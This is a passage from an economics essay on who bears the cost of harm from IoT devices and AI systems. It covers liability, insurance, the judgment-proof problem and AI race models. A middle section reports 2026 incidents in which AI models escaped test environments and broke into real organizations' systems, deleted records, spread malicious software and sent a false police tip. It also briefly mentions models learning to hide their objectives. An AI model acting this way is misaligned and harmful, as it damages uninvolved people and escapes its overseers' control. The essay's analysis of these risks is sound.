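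Noroozian likewise concludes in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* that quarantine works but is costly. Providers do have some reason to act, because many of the hijacked devices are their own routers. Sombatruang, Caulfield and colleagues (2022) surveyed 27 providers and 328 device owners in Japan for *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT* and found that neither group considered securing these devices a priority. Owners were willing to pay for better monitoring and filtering, but the providers' security staff struggled to get support from their own executives. Moore proposes subsidizing the clean-up, the remedy Pigou recommended for activities that benefit outsiders.

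### When a standard works better than liability

Legislators can tell companies what precautions to take, or make them pay for the harm and let them choose their own precautions. It may be best to do some of both, because full liability led vendors in Lam's model to spend too little on preventing attacks.

Suppose a vendor could spend $2 million to find a flaw before criminals do. Its customers could then install a patch, which would save them $3 million in expected losses but take up $1.5 million worth of their time. The search would leave society $500,000 worse off. But if the vendor had to pay fines equal to all its customers' losses, it would search anyway, because searching would save it $3 million in fines and it wouldn't bear the cost of the customers' time. If the fines covered only half of the losses, searching would save the vendor $1.5 million, so it wouldn't search.

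A vendor that expects to find many flaws later has less reason to prevent them. Changing its share of the losses can't correct both its prevention effort and its search for flaws. In Lam's solution, a regulator sets a minimum level of prevention, and partial liability gives the vendor the right incentive to look for flaws afterwards.

If the vendor compensates its customers instead of paying a fine, full liability has the opposite effect, and the vendor spends too much on prevention. Customers who know they will be compensated don't install patches, which makes finding flaws less valuable to the vendor. Partial liability combined with a standard is again the best policy.

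This case for partial liability depends on customers being able to protect themselves. If nobody could, full liability would be enough without a standard in Lam's model, because a vendor that paid for all the harm would face the same costs as society. A small shop owner can buy some protection from floods of traffic but can't patch the other people's cameras that send it. Full liability therefore makes more sense for harm to strangers than for harm to customers.

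It is difficult to make anyone pay the cost. Moore cites research by Shavell and by Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, who found that liability works poorly when companies often escape it or can't afford the damages. For example, an importer with only $1 million in assets would lose no more from a $9 million award than from a $1 million one. Standards work poorly when the regulator doesn't know how much harm is at stake or what to require. Moore thought in 2010 that cybersecurity had all these problems.

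A standard works better than liability for factory-set passwords, because the harm is spread over many strangers and the seller may have little money. Regulators now know what to require, and an inspector can check it by buying two cameras and comparing their passwords. Liability may suit hospital software better. Rules for it are harder to write, since the maker usually knows much more than a regulator about where the flaws might be. The maker may also be able to pay damages, and a patient's family has more reason to sue than someone who couldn't reach a website for an afternoon.

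Even when a regulator sets the right standard, a camera maker that meets it pays nothing for the attacks that still happen, so the camera's price doesn't include their cost and people buy too many cameras. Strict liability would raise the price, but only if the victims could find the maker and a court would let them recover their losses.

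## How much of an AI catastrophe would its developer pay for?

People attacked through a hijacked camera rarely know who made it, and the maker may have little money. The leading AI developers are rich and easy to find, so they can probably pay for most of the small harms they cause. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and the AI harms people worry about most would cost much more than any company is worth.

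### Why developers might spend too little

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied the theory of externalities to AI companies. All three listed OpenAI as their affiliation.

Askell and colleagues argue that customers, lawsuits and regulation all give a company reasons to make its products safe, but weaker reasons to protect people who never bought them. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians as well as passengers. Askell and colleagues expect companies to invest too little in preventing harm to people such as these pedestrians.

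They also thought that the usual incentives were weaker for AI than for most products. As with other software, customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and safety work delays its release.

Askell and colleagues assumed that companies care only about profit in order to study a worst case, and said they didn't find this plausible. They also accepted that companies entering a market late often do better than the first one, in which case there would be less reason to rush.

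The International AI Safety Reports of 2025 and 2026, backed by about 30 governments, raise the concern that competition would lead developers to put speed ahead of managing risk. This problem is separate from the externality. Even a developer that would bear the whole cost of a catastrophe might cut corners if it expected a careless rival to cause one anyway, much as an airline gains less from screening bags when another airline doesn't screen its own.

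### Break-ins, visa forms and a false police tip

In 2026, AI models harmed outsiders without any criminal involvement. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The disclosure prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search the records of its own hacking tests.

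Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model has to break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, Claude did have access, and it broke into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. In October it reported that its models had submitted forms on real websites during other tests.

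| What the model did | When | When Anthropic told those affected |
|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | After finding the case in August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 copied a company's user data and deleted records | Between April and July | From July 27 |
| Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 machines, then entered a security company's database | Between April and July | From July 27 |
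| An unreleased research model broke into a company's systems, then stopped | Between April and July | From July 27 |
| A Claude model filed 20 visa applications with the US State Department | One in May, 19 in August | Early October |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing | July 18 | October 7 |

Most of the victims learned what had happened from Anthropic. The company initially reached two of the three organizations in its July report, and neither had noticed the break-in. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police also didn't know about the false murder tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that authorities criticized the delay.

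The form submissions did little damage. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that none of the visa applications had been processed when Anthropic's reviewers found them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes these and some related cases as having "minimal real-world impact". In some of them, a model got around a restriction to reach data that normally required a token or a fee, so the loss may have been no more than the unpaid fee.

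The break-ins were more serious. Someone had to replace stolen passwords, deal with the deleted records and check what else the models had touched. Anthropic said in July that it was helping to fix the damage at the organizations it had reached. It did not mention paying them or estimate what the break-ins had cost.

Anthropic had substantial costs of its own. It stopped all its hacking tests on July 23 and reviewed about 141,000 test runs, then widened the search to 481 million records. It also agreed to have METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigate for at least eight weeks. This may well have cost Anthropic more than the damage cost the victims, in which case the ratio of external to private cost was below one.

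But most of that cost was voluntary. If Anthropic had never searched its records, it would have avoided the expense and the bad publicity, and some victims might never have known that anything was wrong. If victims can trace only a third of such harm to the developer, a developer that fully compensates them for that third still leaves the other two thirds unpaid.

The government also responded to the incidents. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) links them to a new requirement to report such cases, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the visa applications prompted the first action of President Trump's AI task force. New rules impose a cost on the developer that caused the trouble, but if they apply to the whole industry, the developer's rivals bear part of that cost.

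### What American law would let victims recover

Congress has passed no general law on who pays when AI harms someone, so victims mostly rely on older state law. Someone who is injured or whose property is damaged can sue for negligence, but must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The victim may also be able to sue over a defective product, if the court accepts that an AI system is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring claims of this kind against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The two sides later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

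People who lose only money are in a weaker position. If an AI system shut down a payment network without injuring anyone, most of the shops that lost sales would face the same rule that defeated the credit unions in Massachusetts, and they would probably get nothing, however rich the developer was.

Even when a plaintiff wins, the damages may be less than the harm. When someone dies, courts in most American states compensate the family for its own losses, such as the income the dead person would have provided, but not for the value of the life to the person who died. The total is often well below the $14.2 million that the Department of Transportation uses as the value of preventing one death.

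It is also unclear how courts will divide responsibility between a developer and a user, though a case about a car gives some idea. In 2019 a Tesla driver using the company's Autopilot system reached for a dropped phone and crashed into a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby. In August 2025 a Miami jury assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and two-thirds to the driver. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, but the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla, which has fought the verdict, therefore owed third parties more than the jury's estimate of the whole loss.

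In Florida and some other states, each defendant usually pays only its own share of the damages, so a victim may not recover most of the money when the user is assigned most of the blame. If the user owes two-thirds and has no savings or insurance, the victim gets little more than the developer's third.

Responsibility is harder to divide for general-purpose AI than for a car. One company may train the model, a second may connect it to email and payment systems, and a third may give it a task. The developer didn't choose the task, and the company that did may have been unable to foresee how the model would carry it out.

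Anthropic's incidents show the difficulty, even though no customer was involved. In July the company considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the tests had been set up incorrectly. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real. The first explanation suggests that the people who set up the tests were at fault, and the second suggests that the training was. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but this is not an admission of legal liability.

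The main federal law against hacking might not help the victims much. It lets them sue if they lost at least $5,000, but only if the access was intentional. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular intended the models to enter real systems, and courts have not settled whether anything a model does can count as intentional.

Contracts may move some of the cost back to the developer. Anthropic has agreed to indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) with no upper limit, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). If a stranger successfully sues one of Anthropic's customers over something Claude did, and the indemnity covers the claim, Anthropic pays. But this doesn't help a stranger who has no legal claim against the customer.

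### When the loss is larger than the company

Even if all these legal problems disappeared and courts ordered developers to pay for every dollar of harm, a developer couldn't pay more than it had. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper. A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court would award, so any damages beyond its assets don't deter it.

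The table applies this to an imaginary developer worth $1 trillion. For comparison, it shows what a company could pay from $131 billion, the amount Anthropic had on hand according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The second column converts each loss into deaths at $14.2 million per death.

| Loss | Equivalent in deaths | Most that a developer worth $1 trillion could pay | Most that $131 billion would cover |
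|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 35,000 | 100% | 26% |
| $10 trillion | 700,000 | 10% | 1.3% |
| $100 trillion | 7 million | 1% | 0.13% |
| Human extinction | Everyone | Nothing, since no court would remain | Nothing |

The percentages for the $1 trillion developer are too high, because most of a company's market value reflects the profits investors expect it to make in the future. A developer whose system had just killed 700,000 people would have few customers left, and nobody would pay $1 trillion for it. If it went bankrupt, the victims would also have to share what remained with its other creditors. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and some of the suppliers would have claims too.

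Suppose the $1 trillion developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss is $10 billion, but the developer can lose only $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. Suppose also that a $2 billion safety measure would halve the risk. The measure would reduce the total expected loss by $5 billion but the developer's share by only $500 million, so the developer wouldn't pay for it.

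These are the camera maker's numbers multiplied by a thousand. A court could have corrected the camera maker's incentives by making it pay for a little more than a third of the strangers' losses. The developer still has no financial reason to buy the safety measure, even though the court has already ordered it to pay for all the losses.

A judgment-proof developer has even less reason to limit the size of a disaster. Suppose a measure would reduce the damage an accident causes from $100 trillion to $10 trillion without making the accident less likely. If the accident happened, the measure would save other people $90 trillion but save the developer nothing, because the accident would bankrupt it either way.

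Shavell found that a negligence rule can work better than strict liability when a company can't pay for all the harm. Suppose the measure that halves the risk costs $800 million instead of $2 billion. Under strict liability, it still saves the developer only $500 million, because the developer remains liable for any accident that happens despite it. Under a negligence rule that requires the measure, a developer that adopts it owes nothing after an accident. Adopting it therefore removes the whole $1 billion of expected liability, so the developer does. But this works only if the court knows which measures to require, which is difficult when researchers themselves disagree about how to align an advanced AI system.

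After an extinction, neither rule would make any difference. They would also fail after a disaster that left survivors but no working government.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic discussed some of these risks in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. The risk section of the prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026, had 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

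Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have already got around them. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are, because the models are getting better at hiding their objectives.

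Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than any single insurer, or possibly even the whole insurance industry, could cover. It also said its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Its insurance has already failed to fully cover a much smaller loss, the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright case (Sellers).

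Companies list every serious risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because shareholders may sue over one they left out, so a warning there doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played the danger down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, which is better evidence of what the company's leaders believe.

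A prospectus is also mainly about private costs. In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic wrote that a severe incident could harm customers and the public, and that the company could face legal claims, regulatory costs and a loss of trust. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. The omission isn't surprising, since a prospectus is meant to help investors decide what the shares are worth. A catastrophe that costs $100 trillion is much the same to a shareholder as one that costs $10 trillion, because the shareholder loses the whole investment in either case.

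### Why insurance doesn't fill the gap

Insurance could in theory let a developer pay for more harm than its assets would cover. An insurer that expected to pay for a catastrophe would charge a careless developer more, so the developer would pay some of the cost in advance.

Insurers, by contrast, were preparing in July 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force, and that no insurer in the regular state-licensed market offered a product to replace the lost cover. A few weeks later, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that a standard exclusion was already on thousands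 of general liability policies, which cover injury and damage that a business causes to others.

A few thousand policies is few in a country with millions of businesses, and these exclusions mostly affect companies that use AI rather than those that develop it. But they still matter to third parties. If a building contractor's AI system makes a mistake that injures a passer-by, and the contractor's policy excludes AI, the victim may have to seek compensation from the contractor's own assets or try to sue the developer.

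The exclusions may not last in their present form. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it would rather sell cover for AI than see insurers withdraw it. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over what the new exclusions cover. So many ordinary tasks involve AI that it may be hard to agree on which losses AI caused.

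Insurers couldn't cover the largest losses even if they were willing. American property and casualty insurers together have roughly $1 trillion in capital beyond what they expect to pay in claims, and they need it for hurricanes and earthquakes too.

A developer might not want the insurance anyway. In the earlier example, full cover for a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss would cost at least $10 billion. The developer's own expected loss is only $1 billion, because bankruptcy would protect it from the rest. Nine-tenths of the premium would therefore buy protection for other people, and the developer has no financial reason to pay for that.

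### What developers lose without a lawsuit

Developers can lose customers, staff and share value even if nobody sues. If the shares of a $1 trillion AI developer fell by a third after an accident, as CrowdStrike's did after its outage, its owners would lose about $333 billion, far more than the harm from most accidents.

However, investors have to believe that the damage to the business will last. CrowdStrike recovered within a year because most of its customers stayed. The four break-ins don't seem to have put off Anthropic's customers either. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, when it disclosed them all. That was slower than before, but Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to stronger competition and problems with Anthropic's products.

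A developer may also lose customers by being careful. Anthropic told investors that delaying or restricting a model for further safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Nolan reports that in February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

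A developer may find its staff harder to ignore than its customers, because staff know more about the risks and are difficult to replace. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* describes an Anthropic researcher who quit, warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Askell and colleagues pointed out that technology workers had shown they cared about the effects of what they build.

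Unlike a lawsuit, this kind of pressure can work before anything goes wrong. For example, a researcher can resign over a risk of extinction, after which nobody could sue. But people can respond only to risks they know about, and even a developer may not know how large the risk is if it finds its own models harder to assess. A resignation may also make the company less careful if the replacement is less worried about the risk.

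For shareholders, the loss of customers and staff doesn't add to the limit in the table. They can lose no more than the company's whole value, whether it goes to victims in court or disappears because customers leave. The owners of a $1 trillion developer can't lose more than $1 trillion through their shares, and others bear any harm beyond that.

The makers of the devices in the Mirai botnet are not known to have paid for any of the damage the attackers did, although some later spent money on improving their products. An AI developer would probably pay more than that after a small accident, because its name is on the product, its records may show exactly what the model did, and it can afford to pay. But a developer can lose no more money than it is worth. If it were worth $1 trillion, outsiders would bear at least nine times as much as it did of a $10 trillion loss, and at least 99 times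 as much of a $100 trillion loss. The rough estimate of this ratio for NotPetya was four. These ratios count only money, and leave out the possibility that the developer's staff and owners would be among the dead.

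## Is extinction risk an externality if the developers would die too?

No court could make an AI developer pay damages for human extinction, but the developer's owners and staff would die along with everyone else, which gives them a reason to be careful that the camera maker did not have. If that reason is strong enough, developers might spend as much on alignment as society would want, even if no law required it.

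### Barnett's objection

*Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024), a guide for donors, compared AI companies to chemical companies that pollute rivers. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum on June 24, 2024, Matthew Barnett replied that this seemed wrong. Barnett wrote that AI does impose costs on outsiders, but so does any technology. If AI could cause extinction, developers face that risk too, so Barnett found it unclear why a rational and fully informed developer would race dangerously. Barnett saw a bigger danger in a "knowledge problem", that developers may act unwisely because nobody can easily predict what AI will do to the world over several decades.

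*What if we just…didn't build AGI* (Sharpe 2025) suggested that everyone might privately think it mad to race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the smartest people at almost everything, yet nobody would want to slow down while others surged ahead. Barnett returned to the subject in May 2025 and replied that developers can't leave other people to bear the harm of extinction, as a factory can with its waste. Founders and employees also own billions of dollars' worth of shares that a catastrophe would wipe out. And the main benefits of AI, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would go to everyone, not only the company that got there first. On this view, developers race because they disagree about how large the risks and benefits are.

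Extinction risk can be an externality even if the developers would die too, because most of the harm could still fall on people who had no part in the decision. Developers could share the harm and still ignore most of it, as drivers in a traffic jam ignore most of the delay they cause others. The shared danger is still the best of the arguments that developers have enough reason to be careful. Extinction would also make their shares worthless, but that adds little incentive because dead owners have no use for money. AI's similarity to other technologies is a weak defense, since makers of ordinary products also spend too little on safety when strangers bear the harm.

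### One executive's share of the risk

Suppose an executive is deciding whether to release an AI system that has a 1% chance of killing everyone. At a round $10 million per statistical life, the executive's own risk of death costs $100,000. The same risk costs 340 million Americans $34 trillion. If the release would add $50 million to the value of the executive's shares, a selfish executive would go ahead. (At the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per life, the two costs would be $142,000 and about $48 trillion.)

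The $100,000 figure is surely too low. The value of a statistical life is estimated from choices about very small risks, and someone who would accept $100 for a 1-in-100,000 chance of death might want far more than $100,000 for a 1-in-100 chance. Rich people also tend to pay more for safety.

Suppose the executive has $10 billion in shares and values their own life at $10 billion, a thousand times the $10 million assumed for each other American. The 1% risk of extinction would then cost the executive $100 million, so a release that raised the value of the shares by more than 1% would still be worth it to them. The cost to other Americans would still be about 340,000 times the executive's own.

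Executives have families, and many care about strangers. If an executive also counted the lives of a hundred relatives and friends at $10 million each, a 1% risk of extinction would cost them another $10 million. But to take the whole cost into account, they would have to care about every stranger's life as much as their own.

Barnett's point about shared benefits is harder to answer. If the system would give each American better health and higher income together worth more than $100,000, Americans might reasonably accept the risk too. The release would then be good for society as well as for the executive.

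Even so, the company might spend too little on alignment. Suppose a $1 billion precaution would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9%, a reduction worth $3.4 trillion to Americans. An executive who owned 2% of the company would bear $20 million of the expense, but the reduction in their own risk would be worth only $10,000 to them, or $10 million at the higher value. A selfish executive wouldn't buy the precaution, however good the system was for everyone else.

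### People who aren't alive yet

Extinction would also prevent every future life, and future people can't sue, vote or buy shares. Coase's solution, in which the affected parties bargain over the harm, can't work here because future people don't exist yet.

If births would otherwise continue at roughly the present rate of 130 million a year, extinction would prevent 130 billion lives over the next thousand years, about sixteen times the number of people alive now. Some philosophers think that never being born harms nobody. If they are right, these lives add nothing to the external cost. The $34 trillion figure doesn't depend on counting them.

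Counting them can change the decision, though. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that an advanced AI system would prevent all of these deaths, and that developers could make it safe by waiting ten years. About 600 million people would die during the wait, or 7% of the people alive today. Someone who counted only people alive today might prefer an immediate release with up to a 7% risk of extinction, but wouldn't accept even 0.5% if they also counted the 130 billion.

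Barnett, writing as MatthewJBar, argues that nearly all political debate is about people alive now. Climate change is an exception, but emissions have kept rising through decades of debate because people want cheap fuel. If Barnett is right, a government that answers to living voters will ignore most of this cost too. That would make the cost harder to correct without reducing it.

### The least worried developer goes first

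Developers' estimates of the risk differ, and any one of them can release a dangerous system without the others' consent. Suppose a system is too dangerous to release, and each developer has an 80% chance of realizing this. A single developer would release it 20% of the time. With five developers judging independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 67%, and with ten it is 89%. The philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

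The real numbers would be lower if developers read the same research and so made the same mistakes. Barnett pointed out that the problem also works in reverse. If five regulators could each block a good system, and each had a 20% chance of wrongly doing so, at least one would block it 67% of the time.

Well-informed people disagree about the risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) describes a similar estimate from a researcher whose colleague had just resigned over the danger. But Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that when a former Anthropic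 researcher warned of extinction that September, other AI researchers supported the warning and the Pentagon rejected it.

Barnett would call this an ordinary disagreement about facts. But in most businesses, investors who underestimate a risk mainly lose their own money, whereas a developer who underestimates the risk of extinction imposes it on people who may have judged it correctly. The disagreement may not be entirely honest either, since someone with billions of dollars in shares has a strong motive to believe the risk is small.

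### When a rival will go ahead anyway

Carl Shulman, who had co-written a model of AI races twelve years earlier, replied to Barnett that a developer in a race counts only the risk it adds to the risk its competitors already create.

Suppose a rival is about to release a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone. A developer could release its own system first by skipping some tests, which would raise that system's risk to 11%. The world would then face an 11% risk, but the developer's executives would count only the extra percentage point, because they expected to face the other 10% anyway. The rival might respond by accepting 12%. In this way, companies can reach a level of risk that none of them would have chosen alone. A developer that dropped out would lose its business, and, as Shulman points out, its executives would be about as likely to die as before.

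A company that falls behind also has trouble surviving. Shulman suggests that a developer whose models are a few months out of date might lose money on every sale while its competitors earn a 50% margin. Some executives also fear what a rival would do with so much power. Musk helped found OpenAI partly because he feared that Google's leaders would control AGI.

Barnett thought Musk was unusual, and that people like Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft mostly want ordinary profits. Barnett accepted that competition speeds up AI development, but doubted that it makes development much faster than is best for society. Barnett also argued that companies that felt trapped in a race would lobby for limits on every company while still going as fast as they could, and knew of none that did this.

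There is now some evidence of this pattern. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying in September, "We need to slow down," while Anthropic was still developing more capable models. One interview is much weaker evidence than a lobbying campaign, but it is roughly what Shulman would expect. He thinks most AI company leaders who believe they can build AGI would take an extra year or two for safety work if they had no competitors.

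Shulman opposes a pause by the United States alone because it would let China catch up and leave both countries less time for safety work when it mattered most. In the comments on Sharpe's essay, Larks replied that a pause might instead give the other country such a long lead that it could relax. The other country might also stop hurrying, or slow down because it had been copying the leader. Shulman agreed that these things could happen but thought a narrower gap was more likely.

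### How a race can make everyone less careful

Shulman's earlier model appeared in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the safety level it chose. If the AI isn't safe, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

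A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" toward that rival. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. At 0.5, it is worth half as much as the team's own success.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, and nobody knows how capable either team is. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time and there are no disasters. But a team that lowers its safety to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by 1 percentage point, which adds 0.01 to its expected utility. The extra 1% risk of disaster matters to the team only in the half of races it wins, so it subtracts only 0.005. Both teams therefore take the risk.

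The two teams keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5. At that point, another small cut would gain a team exactly what it would lose, because a safe outcome is only half as likely as with full safety. Half of all races then end in disaster. Both teams would have been better off with full safety, which would have given each a 50% chance of building a safe AI instead of 25%.

When nobody knows anyone's capability, the general formula for the safety level is:

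safety = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

If the result is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. The probabilities of disaster in the table come from this formula and two others from the report, with a maximum capability of 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
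| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In all of these cases, a disaster is more likely when there are more teams. It is also more likely when teams know how capable they or their rivals are, partly because a team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind could lose by being careful.

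These probabilities depend on assumptions that nobody has measured, so they aren't forecasts. One assumption is that all safety work slows a team down, and another is the ratio between capability and safety. If the maximum capability were 2, two teams with an enmity of 1 and no information would take full precautions, because cutting corners would rarely change who won.

Enmity matters most in the dispute between Barnett and Shulman. An enmity of 1 means that an executive considers a competitor's success as bad as dying, which must be rare. If the benefits of AI go to everyone, as Barnett expects, enmity should be low, since the executive of a losing company would still get new medicines. Enmity could be high if the winner gains power over everyone else, and it may well be higher between governments than between companies.

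### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first circulated in December 2025) models two rivals who would each suffer the full harm of a catastrophe. In the model, making the catastrophe larger does nothing to deter them from racing.

In an example with invented numbers, two sides are competing to deploy an AI system. It is worth $500 billion to the side that deploys it first and nothing to the other, and deploying it costs $90 billion. The system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost each side $9 trillion, so each side's expected loss from the catastrophe is $900 billion.

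| What happens | First side's expected result | Other side's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| One side deploys | −$540 billion | −$900 billion |
| Neither deploys | $0 | $0 |

The first side expects to gain $450 billion from the system (90% of $500 billion), then loses $900 billion from the catastrophe and $90 billion in costs, for a net loss of $540 billion. But if the other side is about to deploy anyway, going first is $360 billion better than going second.

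The size of the catastrophe does not affect that comparison, because both sides lose the same amount whoever goes first. If the catastrophe cost each side $18 trillion, the expected loss would be $1.44 trillion from going first and $1.8 trillion from going second, still a difference of $360 billion. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

With the original numbers, going first beats going second whenever the system is worth more than $100 billion, but the side that deploys it can expect to gain only if it is worth more than $1.1 trillion. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. Doubling the cost of the catastrophe widens the region by raising its upper limit to $2.1 trillion, while the lower limit stays the same.

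Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to avoid a nuclear war, so the more destructive that war would be, the more reason it has to wait. In the AI race, waiting doesn't protect a country from a rival's mistake.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy. If each side expected the other to hold back, deploying would cost it $540 billion and waiting would cost it nothing, so both would wait. Similarly, each of the two airlines Kunreuther and Heal described would screen its bags if it trusted the other to do so. Tan acknowledges a 2025 finding by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation that mutual restraint can be stable when the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. According to Tan, the results differ because they modeled the choice before a race begins, whereas in Tan's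 model the race is already under way.

The cancellation also requires both sides' systems to be equally dangerous. If the rival would wait until its system had a 95% chance of being safe, going second would cost only $450 billion, so letting the rival go first would be better.

A side that believes its own system is safer has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has only an 88% chance. Going first then lowers its expected loss from a catastrophe by 2% of $9 trillion, or $180 billion. That is more than the $90 billion cost of deployment, so the side would deploy first even if its system were worth nothing. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people who fear extinction most may have the strongest reason to race.

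If a developer is right that its rival is less safe, going first does make the world slightly safer. But each of the two may be sure that it is the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong.

Tan calculates what is best for society by adding up only the two rivals' losses. The rivals therefore deploy too early even by a standard that ignores the rest of humanity.

### Why people who fear extinction keep building AI

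When asked in September 2025 for the probability that AI destroys humanity, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). That phrase probably covers more than extinction. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interprets it as including catastrophic misuse of AI and threats to social systems, and notes that Amodei put more emphasis on the 75% chance that things go really well.

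Amodei reportedly owns about 2% of Anthropic, a stake that would have been worth about $19 billion at the $965 billion valuation that Fortune (2026) gave in June. At $10 million per statistical life, a 25% risk of death costs $2.5 million. It seems more likely that Amodei thinks Anthropic adds little to the risk, or reduces it, than that he is accepting the risk for the money. Few people would accept a one-in-four chance of dying for any amount, least of all if they were already rich.

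Amodei's own explanations fit this reading. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable". If it is inevitable, one company can't prevent it by stopping. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's founders concluded that such an important technology needed to be built well, partly because AI models are so hard to predict and control. Tan adds that Amodei wants Anthropic at the front of the field so that it has more influence over the industry's safety standards.

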